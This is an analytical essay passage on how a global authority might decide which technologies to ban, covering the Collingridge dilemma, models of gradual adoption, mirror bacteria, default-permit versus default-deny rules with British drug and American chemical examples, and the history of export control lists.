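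The correction greatly weakens the million-to-one argument, because huge stakes now count on both sides. It also undoes the argument for blocking everything, since a general halt would stop people from developing defences. Drug regulation offers a real but much smaller example. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". If officials had insisted on the usual timetable, they would have avoided the risk of approving a bad vaccine, but more people would have caught the disease.

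r may be even harder to estimate than p. Both numbers are tiny, and a small error in either could reverse the decision. Developers would also have a strong incentive to claim that their work protected people. Scientists who make viruses more transmissible in the lab already say their work helps others prepare for pandemics, and it is hard to tell how much it helps.

Estimating r also makes it harder to keep the enforcer narrow. An enforcer that considers only p only has to look for dangers. To estimate r, it also has to know what other catastrophes threaten, which defences people are developing, and whether another technology could do the same job more safely. This seems close to planning research. The founders must choose between an enforcer that ignores the protective value of what it bans and one that forms a view on a large part of science.

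### Why it might classify too little

Some pressures work in the opposite direction. A company that expects to earn billions from a technology will spend heavily to persuade the enforcer that it is safe. The people who would die in a catastrophe don't know who they are, and some may not have been born. Lobbying raises f for the official, because a false alarm now brings lawsuits and calls from angry ministers. Companies could also push for too many bans by lobbying against rivals' products, but they would probably spend more on defending their own.

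Vetoes also make bans less likely, because when every member of a council must agree to a ban, the member with the highest threshold decides. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, either the United States or China can veto a lasting restriction. If China would lose ten times as much from a ban as the United States would, and a catastrophe would hurt them equally, China's threshold would be roughly ten times as high. Any technology with a risk between the two thresholds would stay legal, even though the United States would have good reason to forbid it.

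Neither lobbying nor vetoes would matter for a hazard nobody had imagined, because nobody would propose a ban. The test that catches 99 per cent of dangerous proposals can do so only for the kinds of danger its designers considered. If half of all catastrophic technologies are of other kinds, and the test flags those no more often than safe ones, it will catch only about half of the total. Lowering the threshold for known dangers would not help, because the enforcer would block more virology and AI research but still allow the unfamiliar technology, whose risk it would estimate at zero.

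## When can a technology be judged dangerous?

An enforcer that overlooks an unfamiliar danger may recognize it after people have used the technology for some years, but by then the technology may be much harder to stop. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

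Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, whole societies depended on cars.

People were complaining about cars in 1908. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows one member asking the government to warn manufacturers that it would stop registering cars capable of more than 20 miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, wanted it to consider banning cars capable of more than 15 miles an hour from public roads, because fast cars stirred up dust and ruined the surface. A classifier that year would probably have put dust near the top of its list of dangers, and its rules would have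 done little about lead.

Collingridge called the later difficulty entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. He didn't expect better forecasting to help, because he thought people make these decisions without knowing the possible outcomes or even their rough probabilities. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. This means keeping several options open and avoiding projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

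### The chance that a late ban fails

The earlier threshold rule compared a ban with permission and left out the possibility of waiting. To include it, let e be the chance that a ban no longer works by the time people recognize the harm. An enforcer that waits suffers the loss L only if the technology is dangerous and the late ban fails. Acting early is therefore better when:

p × e × L > (1 − p) × B

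As before, p is the probability that the technology is catastrophic, and B is the benefit the world loses if the enforcer bans a harmless one.

Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance (p) of being catastrophic, and a catastrophe would cause a loss (L) 1,000 times the benefit of a harmless technology (B). A new refrigerant comes from a few large chemical plants, so a late ban has only a 1 per cent chance of failing. The expected loss is 0.1B from waiting and 0.99B from an early ban, so the enforcer should wait. Nobody could collect a new microbe once it had spread through soil. If a late ban on it has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the expected loss from waiting is 9B, and the enforcer should ban it at once. Both technologies have the same p and L, and at these values the enforcer should act early whenever the chance that a late ban fails (e) is above about 10 per cent.

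The rule ignores any harm that people suffer before they recognize the danger, so it makes waiting look better than it is. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" case, the first sign of danger is the planet's destruction. In that case, e is 1 and the rule is the same as the earlier one.

Sometimes the enforcer can reduce e without banning a technology. A company that keeps an AI model on its own computers can switch it off when somebody discovers a danger, but it can't do this once it has published the weights. An enforcer that was unsure about a model could let people use it but forbid publication of the weights until it knew more. This follows Collingridge's advice, and the loss would usually be much smaller than B.

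Croy doubts that the advice is usable, because somebody who can't predict a technology's effects can't predict what it would cost to monitor or correct them either. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. The same objection applies to e, which the enforcer has to estimate while the technology is new, though e is often easier to estimate than p. Biologists know from the start that a microbe can reproduce, and engineers know whether a product needs a large factory. Estimating e is harder when the obstacle to a late ban is social. Few people in 1908 would have guessed that cities would be built around the car.

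### Adopting a technology slowly

An enforcer could also let a technology spread gradually and watch what happens. Economists have modeled this, mostly with AI in mind. They disagree about how fast to go, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some can't switch back to the old technology. People learn about the risk only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming, no matter how many sectors use the technology.

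In this model, a sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck and by the loss from being stuck. The chance of getting stuck plays the same role as e. If that chance were zero, a sector could adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

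It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If no disaster has happened by then, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind will have fallen from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

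If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a more powerful technology because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes a short delay matter less compared with the benefits still to come.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, starting in the most profitable sectors even if it would do the most harm to others there. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting firms in other sectors choose freely. A narrow enforcer could do the same, but it would need to know a lot about each sector.

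The 40-year figure depends on guesses. The 20 per cent is double the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts a different question, about existential risk. The damage is also much milder than the kind an enforcer would worry about, since it is a loss of output that the survivors can measure.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that delay helps people learn about harms. If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to notice the harm before the second.

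Suppose that d is three times b and that the planner values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Someone who ignored learning would adopt the technology if the chance of harm was below one in three. Someone who counted the value of learning, and could abandon the technology afterwards, should adopt it fully at anything up to about 49 per cent. (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in this formula where the payoffs it assumes give a plus, which would raise the figure to 90 per cent.)

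If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should adopt fully only when the chance of harm is below about 21 per cent. When the chance is exactly one in three, the best plan is to adopt at half scale and wait for news. Some adoption is still worthwhile at that level of risk because the planner learns from it.

Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms that mainly concern him, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It works badly for the technologies a narrow enforcer exists to stop. He assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial does little harm and gives a warning. But a small trial of a self-spreading pathogen could kill as many people as a large one.

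In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn in both ways. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They show that no policy does better in the worst case than capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at whatever level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A firm with private reasons for caution can go slower, and on average this helps everyone else too.

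They also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this speed limit is the only policy of those with the same worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This would be useful for an enforcer that nobody can overrule, because nobody could hold it to a promise either. But the regulator has to measure the scale of the technology, which is easier for AI training runs than for ideas in biology. It also has to keep supervising developers, whereas a permanent ban or permission would let it stop deciding. If even the smallest amount of a technology could be fatal, the right limit might be zero, which is a ban.

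Waiting can also give people time to build defences. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone makes a dangerous discovery and closing when protection becomes affordable. A technology might therefore belong on the list for only a decade. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time.

### Mirror life

Biologists have made one serious attempt to classify a technology, mirror bacteria, as dangerous before anyone has built it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

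In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* against making a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune response in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. Adamala and her co-authors thought that nobody could make such an organism for at least a decade. They wanted scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

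A mirror organism is an unusually good candidate for an early ban. It would reproduce, so e is close to 1. B looks small, because chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. These molecules could become long-lasting medicines, since the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Adamala and her co-authors did not want to stop work on mirror molecules.

Scientists disagree more about the research in between, and at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 they discussed where to draw the line. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would let chemists produce large mirror proteins much more easily. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. A ribosome in a test tube can't reproduce, so a ban on the later steps might still work, but each completed step leaves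 less time to impose it. A mirror ribosome also has larger benefits than a living mirror organism. The rule therefore doesn't clearly favour an early ban, and reasonable people could put the line on either side of the ribosome.

Researchers can safely test only parts of the warning, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, because testing all of it would require the organism itself. So the judgement has to rest partly on theory, as it did for the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

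In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in July 1945, proved them right. The yield calculation for the Castle Bravo test nine years later was wrong, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

To rule out a burning atmosphere, the physicists only had to show that hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They could make assumptions that favoured ignition and check that it still would not happen. The Bravo team had to predict the actual yield, which depended on knowing every reaction that mattered, and they had dismissed one. An enforcer should therefore put more trust in a calculation that leaves a wide margin for error. But a margin does not protect against a process that everybody has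 overlooked. Two cases are too few to show how often experts overlook one, and the record could never include a mistaken all-clear about the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived to report it.

### Is the dilemma overstated?

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a critical article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that knowledge and control often conflict but argues that control is still possible. A new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. For example, engineers can measure the exhaust from a new kind of engine, and toxicologists may already know how it affects people. Governments have often cleaned up such pollution, though usually after a delay.

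The article also disputes Collingridge's use of nuclear power as a leading example. It is hard to predict how a reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, competent organizations run most of them, and designers can add several layers of protection. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Nuclear power's safety record is good evidence that people can manage a danger without fully understanding it, although a few decades may be too short to reveal the rarest accidents.

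*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments struggle most with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with technologies whose effects depend on how people behave, and with vague categories such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. A rule written for a vague category may restrict harmless work and miss the dangerous work. A narrow enforcer would face these difficulties in a large share of its judgments.

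Scientific research that might threaten humanity is an intermediate case. Experts know little about the risks, but governments fund much of the work and the researchers mostly know one another, so a pause is fairly easy to arrange. Scientists have paused some genetic research and reviewed the risks of particle accelerators before switching them on. Nothing terrible followed, but according to the article, this may have been luck.

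Croy also thinks that Collingridge draws too sharp a line between ignorance and knowledge. Most technologies are somewhere in between. The electric car, for example, was fairly new in 1990, yet people could predict its effects far better than anyone could have predicted those of the petrol car in 1908. Croy wants developers to pursue some options that are easy to correct, but he doesn't insist that every technology be so. This seems right for ordinary technologies, but the case for insisting is much stronger when a single mistake could kill a billion people.

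### When one authority decides for the whole world

A global enforcer would find it easier to act late. Today a government that bans an established technology risks its companies moving abroad or a rival country continuing to use it. An authority with power everywhere could close every factory at once. This reduces e, so waiting becomes less dangerous. Global authority would make little difference for a mirror bacterium, which could keep reproducing after a ban.

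The enforcer would also find it harder to discover that an early ban was a mistake. When countries make their own rules, each can learn from the others. After the American drug law of 1962, the United States introduced fewer new drugs relative to Britain, which is part of the evidence that the law held back new drugs. American officials learned how much harm thalidomide could do because other countries had allowed it. Under a worldwide ban, no country would be using the technology, so none could provide evidence that it was harmless. The researchers who knew most about it would also have moved to other fields.

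Let k be the chance that nobody ever corrects a mistaken early ban. The earlier rule assumed that k was 1. If a corrected ban costs almost nothing, acting early is better when:

p × e × L > (1 − p) × k × B

Suppose again that L is 1,000 times B. If governments act separately, e might be 50 per cent and k 20 per cent, and an early ban is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 2,500. If a global enforcer reduces e to 10 per cent but raises k to 90 per cent, the threshold becomes about 1 in 112, so the enforcer should require a probability about 22 times as high before it bans something early. These numbers are invented, and they make separate governments look more effective than they would be, because their early bans would probably leave the technology legal somewhere. But lowering e and raising k both raise the threshold, so an authority that can act late, and can't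 easily learn that it acted too soon, should be more willing to wait.

A global enforcer might not recognize that a ban was a mistake. Nobody could identify the people the ban had harmed, and no foreign rival would be selling the forbidden product, so officials could go on believing that they had prevented a catastrophe. Genus and Stirling describe how a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. That error led people to underestimate a danger. If one body controlled all the research on a forbidden subject, an error that exaggerated a danger could last just as long.

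A global enforcer does badly by Collingridge's standards because it would take years to build, be enormous, and need a worldwide inspection system with little other use. He also thought that learning by trial and error required different groups to share power, each with a veto. Supporters of an enforcer can answer that some catastrophes leave no chance to try again. That is a good reason to ban mirror bacteria early, but a much weaker reason to ban a technology that the enforcer could still recall in ten years.

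## Should new research be allowed until banned or banned until cleared?

However early the enforcer acts, there will be a great deal of research it has not yet judged, and it needs a rule for that research. Under default-permit, scientists may go ahead with a project unless the enforcer has forbidden it. Under default-deny, they must wait until the enforcer has cleared it.

A default-permit rule puts the burden of proof on the authority, which has to make a case against the research, while a default-deny rule puts it on the researchers, who have to make a case for it. Until the authority answers, scientists can go ahead with an experiment under default-permit but have to wait under default-deny. Lawmakers can combine features of both rules, for example by making applicants prove that their work is safe but letting them start if they hear nothing within 90 days.

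### The precautionary principle

People who favour default-deny often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in several strengths. Governments adopted a weak version in 1992, in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This version doesn't assign the burden of proof, so a government could follow it and still let people do as they liked until it had reasonable evidence of danger.

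The strong version moves the burden of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* (1998) places it on the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public". The statement covers "all human endeavors" and applies whenever an activity raises "threats of harm", whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, uses stricter wording in *We support the precautionary principle* (2001). The proponent must prove "harmlessness", and the group's version of the Rio sentence omits "cost-effective".

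A literal requirement to prove research harmless would be impossible to meet, because scientists do experiments to find out what they don't know. The Wingspread wording is more workable because it doesn't specify how much proof is enough, so an authority could accept good evidence that a catastrophe was very unlikely. How much default-deny restricts research therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof the authority chooses.

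### The case for permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, written for the Mercatus Center, Thierer (2016) defends the opposite default. He argues that the starting point should be "innovation allowed", with inventors free to develop and use something new without officials' approval unless those who want a restriction can justify it.

Thierer's main argument is that people learn by trying things and failing. Thomas Edison said of his failed light bulbs that he had found 10,000 ways that would not work. Thierer also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that if experiments become more expensive, people will run fewer of them and existing dangers will last longer. Thierer thinks worst cases dominate public debate partly because bad news sells and lobby groups gain from alarm. He also thinks people usually find ways to adapt.

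This argument is persuasive for most of his examples, such as the taxi commissions that tried to keep out Uber, or the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. But Edison could try again after his failures, which would not be possible after a failure with a black ball.

Thierer allows exceptions, and mentions uranium and bazookas. He thinks precaution might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a technology had to meet all five conditions, many of Bostrom's black balls would not qualify. A mirror bacterium would fail two, because any harm is years away and its probability is unknown. In ordinary speech, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people is "highly improbable", but the expected death toll is a million. Thierer also wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits in each case.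 Doing that properly would include those expected deaths, so his two pieces of advice can conflict.

### When the reviewers can't keep up

Suppose that scientists submit 10,000 proposals a year and the authority can review 6,000. Under default-deny, the other 4,000 join a queue. Under default-permit, they go ahead unexamined. If neither number changes and the authority takes proposals in order, this is the result:

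| After | Queue under default-deny | Wait for a new proposal | Unexamined projects under default-permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,000 | 8 months | 4,000 |
| 5 years | 20,000 | 3 years 4 months | 20,000 |
| 10 years | 40,000 | 6 years 8 months | 40,000 |

The queue would probably stop growing eventually because people would stop applying. The authority's statistics would then improve without anyone being better off.

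Suppose also that one of the 10,000 proposals is catastrophic. Under default-permit, it has a 40 per cent chance of escaping review if officials pick at random. A quick screen that put it among the 6,000 they review nine times out of ten would cut that chance to 10 per cent. Under default-deny, officials could use the same screen to release the 4,000 least suspicious proposals without a full review. That would clear the queue, but again leave a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous proposal went ahead without a full review. With a shortage of reviewers and a decent screen, the two rules could therefore allow the same research.

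Without a screen, the choice depends on the stakes. By the earlier threshold rule, a proposal with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is worth blocking if the loss would be more than about 10,000 times the benefit of a harmless project. A delay sacrifices less of that benefit than a permanent ban. If waiting loses only a tenth of it, holding the proposal back makes sense once the loss is about 1,000 times the benefit. This argument weakens as the queue gets longer.

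### Recreational drugs in Britain

Britain has tried both rules on recreational drugs. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers take advice from an expert council and add harmful substances to a list. Chemists got round the list by slightly changing the molecules, and shops sold the results as "legal highs" until ministers listed those too.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default for sellers. It bans producing or supplying for human consumption anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, as well as health care and scientific research. Prosecutors have to prove that a substance is psychoactive, but not that it is harmful.

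The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs. In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7 per cent in 2015/16 (about 244,000 people) to 0.4 per cent in 2016/17 (about 143,000). Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent. The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused the decline, because overall use of other illegal drugs did not fall.

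The Act was also meant to end the "cat and mouse" game with chemists, but it was less successful at that. Government laboratories found eight new substances in 2016/17, the same number as the year before, though the numbers are small and the sample selective. The total variety did shrink. A Welsh project that tests drugs sent in by the public identified 73 of these substances in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before. The Home Office suggested chemists still had reason to invent new drugs because the 1971 Act carries heavier penalties and because they also sell to countries with different laws. A global enforcer could remove the second reason.

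Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use in prisons stayed high and in some cases rose. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

The figures can't show how much of the decline the change of default caused. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and police had already closed many shops before it began. In December 2016 ministers also added a large group of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 list, which may account for some of the decline. The household survey misses prisoners and most homeless people, who were among the heaviest users. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, is more critical than the Home Office and finds a gap between politically expedient legislation and what reduces harm.

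The blanket ban did not end the work of classification either. Ministers put 29 more drugs on the 1971 list in June 2017 because they wanted the heavier penalties. Judges had to rule on nitrous oxide. They found that it was psychoactive and that canisters of it did not count as medicine if the makers and sellers had no medical purpose. The Home Office knew of no evidence that the Act had harmed research or any other exempt activity. This is mildly reassuring, although a laboratory that quietly dropped a project would leave little evidence.

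### Industrial chemicals in America and Europe

The United States offers a closer comparison, because the same agency has applied both defaults to new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. According to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the company could start 90 days later unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. In 2009 GAO reported that the law didn't require companies to test the roughly 700 new chemicals that came onto the market each year, and that most companies didn't test them voluntarily. The EPA therefore usually had to assess a new chemical without test results from the company.

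In 2016 Congress reversed the default. The 90-day deadline remains, but the company now has to wait until the EPA has formally decided what risk the chemical poses. Of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent on time. The agency mainly blamed a staff shortage, and GAO also blamed its poor workforce planning.

An industry association's count, published in Chemical Processing, was even worse, with 28 of 399 pending reviews on schedule. Bennett of PEER, a campaign group, replied that 36 scientists were handling all the requests and that companies sent them poor information, sometimes only a chemical's name and the abstract of one study.

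The dispute reached the Senate in March 2026. The National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that Richard Engler, a chemist testifying for an industry coalition, blamed delays in reviewing new chemicals on the vague phrase "may present unreasonable risk" rather than on missing data. He said the phrase had led the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, including some mild enough for its own list of safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who used to run the agency's chemical safety office, said that about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of new chemicals but was falling further behind its statutory deadlines overall.

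A draft Senate bill would keep a review for most new chemicals but lower the standard of proof. The EPA would have to find that a chemical "is not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, rather than that it "will not" (The New Lede, *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates asked the Senate not to weaken the law, saying that children would suffer (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

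The EPA's power to charge companies fees for reviewing chemicals was due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Marrapese 2026, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*). Before 2016, a cut in the agency's budget would have let more chemicals through with little examination, but now it would delay more of them. Under default-deny, whoever controls the reviewers' budget can slow a whole industry without passing a law.

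A stricter default for new chemicals also does nothing about old ones. The American inventory contained 86,631 chemicals in February 2022, and the EPA had never evaluated most of them. A company may find it easier to keep using one of these than to seek clearance for a safer replacement. The European Union's REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, covers both existing and new chemicals. The Congressional Research Service (2007) thought this might remove a disincentive to innovate, though representatives of the American chemical industry called the law "impractical".

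REACH makes companies responsible for assessing safety and applies its strictest rules to a listed minority of chemicals. To use a chemical "of very high concern", a company needs authorization and generally has to show that it can control the risks, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, which compares the European and American laws. For other chemicals, the main requirement is to supply data. Under the proposal described in GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), companies had to submit more data before their production reached certain levels.

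The American deadlines measure how fast the EPA works, and can't show whether the new rule has prevented any illness. Congress changed several parts of the law at once, and nobody can count the chemicals that companies never submitted because they expected a long wait. Comparing the United States with Europe would be harder still, because the two economies make different things.

### Rules in between

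Few real systems rely purely on either default. Many have a safe harbour, a category of work that needs no clearance, like the British exemption for research or the exemptions for low-volume chemicals in the Senate draft. Safe harbours save officials from reviewing things that are almost certainly harmless. But they also make officials more likely to miss something dangerous, because nobody examines exempt work, and people who want to avoid a review will design their work to qualify.

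A safe harbour based on size suits dangers that grow with quantity, such as many kinds of pollution. It would be a poor rule for a pathogen that can spread from a single vial, because a small but dangerous project could go ahead without review. It can also send large but harmless projects to the reviewers.

Under deemed approval, an application is approved automatically if the authority doesn't decide by a deadline. American law worked like this for chemicals until 2016 and for drugs until 1962. This rule makes the authority more likely to miss dangerous research, especially when it is short of staff, and companies could exploit it by submitting many applications at once. Letting officials extend the deadline would help them with difficult cases. But if they can extend it indefinitely, as under the earlier draft treaty on superintelligence, applicants are in practice back under default-deny.

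Under a notification-only rule, scientists tell the authority what they are doing and carry on without waiting for a reply. Harmless projects lose only the time it takes to fill in a form. The authority is more likely to miss dangerous work than under default-deny, but it knows where the work is happening, so a late ban has a better chance of succeeding. Even so, a late ban offers little protection if the first experiment could be fatal.

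Sandboxed testing lets people try something under restricted conditions, such as a sealed laboratory or an isolated computer network. It can reduce both kinds of error if the trial resembles ordinary use. If the danger appears only on a large scale or in the open environment, a clean result makes officials more likely to miss it, because they will trust the test. If containment fails, the test itself may cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out.

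### When is default-deny reasonable?

The American experience suggests that a "banned until cleared" rule works only in a small field, since a few hundred chemicals a year were enough to overwhelm a national agency. Few laboratories are close to making a mirror cell, and a handful of competent reviewers could probably read every serious proposal to work on one.

It also works best against people the authorities can find. Before the British ban, the National Crime Agency knew of 104 websites in the country that seemed to be selling the drugs. The owners of 68 closed them or stopped selling, 17 said they had moved to other parts of the EU, and 19 stayed active. A worldwide ban would have left the 17 with nowhere to go. It would have made less difference to the street dealers, many of whom were already selling heroin and crack. Similarly, someone who wants to kill a billion people will not apply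 for a research licence. The licence system can stop him only indirectly, by preventing honest scientists from working out a method he could use.

Default-deny should also be limited to research whose potential harm is hard to reverse. If a late ban would probably work, notification gives much of the same protection without making anyone wait. A mirror bacterium is a much better candidate for default-deny because a late ban could not undo its release.

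Huge numbers of people work in biology and computer science, and most of their projects could not cause a catastrophe. If research in these fields were banned until cleared, people would need a licence to find things out, and nearly all the applicants would be harmless. The British and American laws are a poor guide to how this would work, because they mainly regulate products. The draft agreement on superintelligence is a closer comparison because it has a whitelist of AI training techniques, but the whitelist applies only above a certain amount of computing.

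Research is also harder to license than a product. A chemical company can describe the chemical it wants to sell, but a scientist often can't describe her next experiment until she has seen the result of the last one. If every experiment needed its own clearance, a student could do at most six experiments in a four-year doctorate, even with the eight-month wait in the first row of the table.

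## How do international control lists change, and do they grow?

Under either default, the enforcer needs a list of the research it forbids or the research it has cleared. Governments already maintain international lists of sensitive technology, mainly to control exports, and have extended, cut and argued about such lists since before the First World War.

Export control lists restrict items without banning them. A company that wants to sell a listed laser abroad applies to its own government for a licence, which it will probably get, and it can normally use the laser at home without permission. An enforcer's list would restrict people far more, but whoever writes it would have the same problem of keeping a written definition of dangerous technology up to date.

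### Who keeps the lists

The broadest lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology such as lasers, sensors, aircraft engines and computers. Three other groups are more specialized. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. All four groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a change.

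Wassenaar has no formal power to inspect or enforce, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that its members' export controls differ in practice. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) reports that Russia and Ukraine treated the dual-use list only as a reference.

Wassenaar replaced CoCom in 1996. CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from communist countries during the Cold War. It was more like an enforcer, because a French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to China needed the committee's approval. None of the four present groups has the power to approve or block a sale.

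### From a proposal to a law

Only a member government can submit a proposal to change a list, but the idea can come from almost anyone. A licensing officer may find an entry confusing, a defence ministry may worry about a new technology, or a company may complain that its foreign rivals can sell the same product freely.

Evans describes how Wassenaar handles these proposals, which number about 60 a year. A government that wants to add an item explains the military danger. In a 2007 proposal, for example, a government argued that fibre lasers were small and light enough to make a portable weapon for dazzling people. A government that wants to remove an item usually argues that it fails one of the criteria for listing: it isn't important to military capability, countries outside the group sell it, nobody can control it effectively, or another group already covers it.

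Technical experts from the member countries discuss the proposals in the spring and autumn, with informal talks over the summer. They form working groups on the harder proposals, and specialists from industry may attend as members of their national delegations. If everyone agrees, the change goes to the annual meeting in December for political approval. Otherwise the experts can try again the next year, but by an unwritten rule the sponsor has to withdraw and rewrite a proposal after three years without agreement.

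Each government must then put the change into its own law, which can take longer than the negotiations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the first list in *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (1998), 18 months after governments had approved the Arrangement. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) came 21 months after the 2018 meeting, though *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took only ten. The European Union was about as slow with missile technology. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), its list of November 2025 included changes that the missile group had published in March 2024.

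These delays caused particular trouble with computers. CoCom tried several definitions of a powerful computer, but engineers kept designing machines that fell outside them. It finally settled on "composite theoretical performance", a measure its experts had invented for the purpose. No company used this measure, so manufacturers had to run extra tests to find out whether they needed a licence. In the 1990s a computer's performance was likely to double in the two years or so between a proposal and its adoption, so Wassenaar's delegates had to guess where to put the threshold. Then people learned to link ordinary computers into a very powerful network, which made the performance of a single machine a poor guide to the computing power available.

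### Have the lists grown?

A control list can get longer while covering less, so counting pages or entries is a poor way to measure its growth. CoCom's European members wanted to trade with the East and often got its controls narrowed, which lengthened the text because it took more words to describe fewer goods. The current EU list, for instance, specifies a type of detector and a range of wavelengths rather than infrared cameras in general.

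The most extreme expansion happened during the First World War. The Declaration of London of 1909 had sorted goods into three lists: those useful only in war, those useful in both war and peace, and those that ships could carry freely. Governments could move goods to a stricter list without anyone else's consent. Evans writes that by the end of the war, essentially all trade had become contraband.

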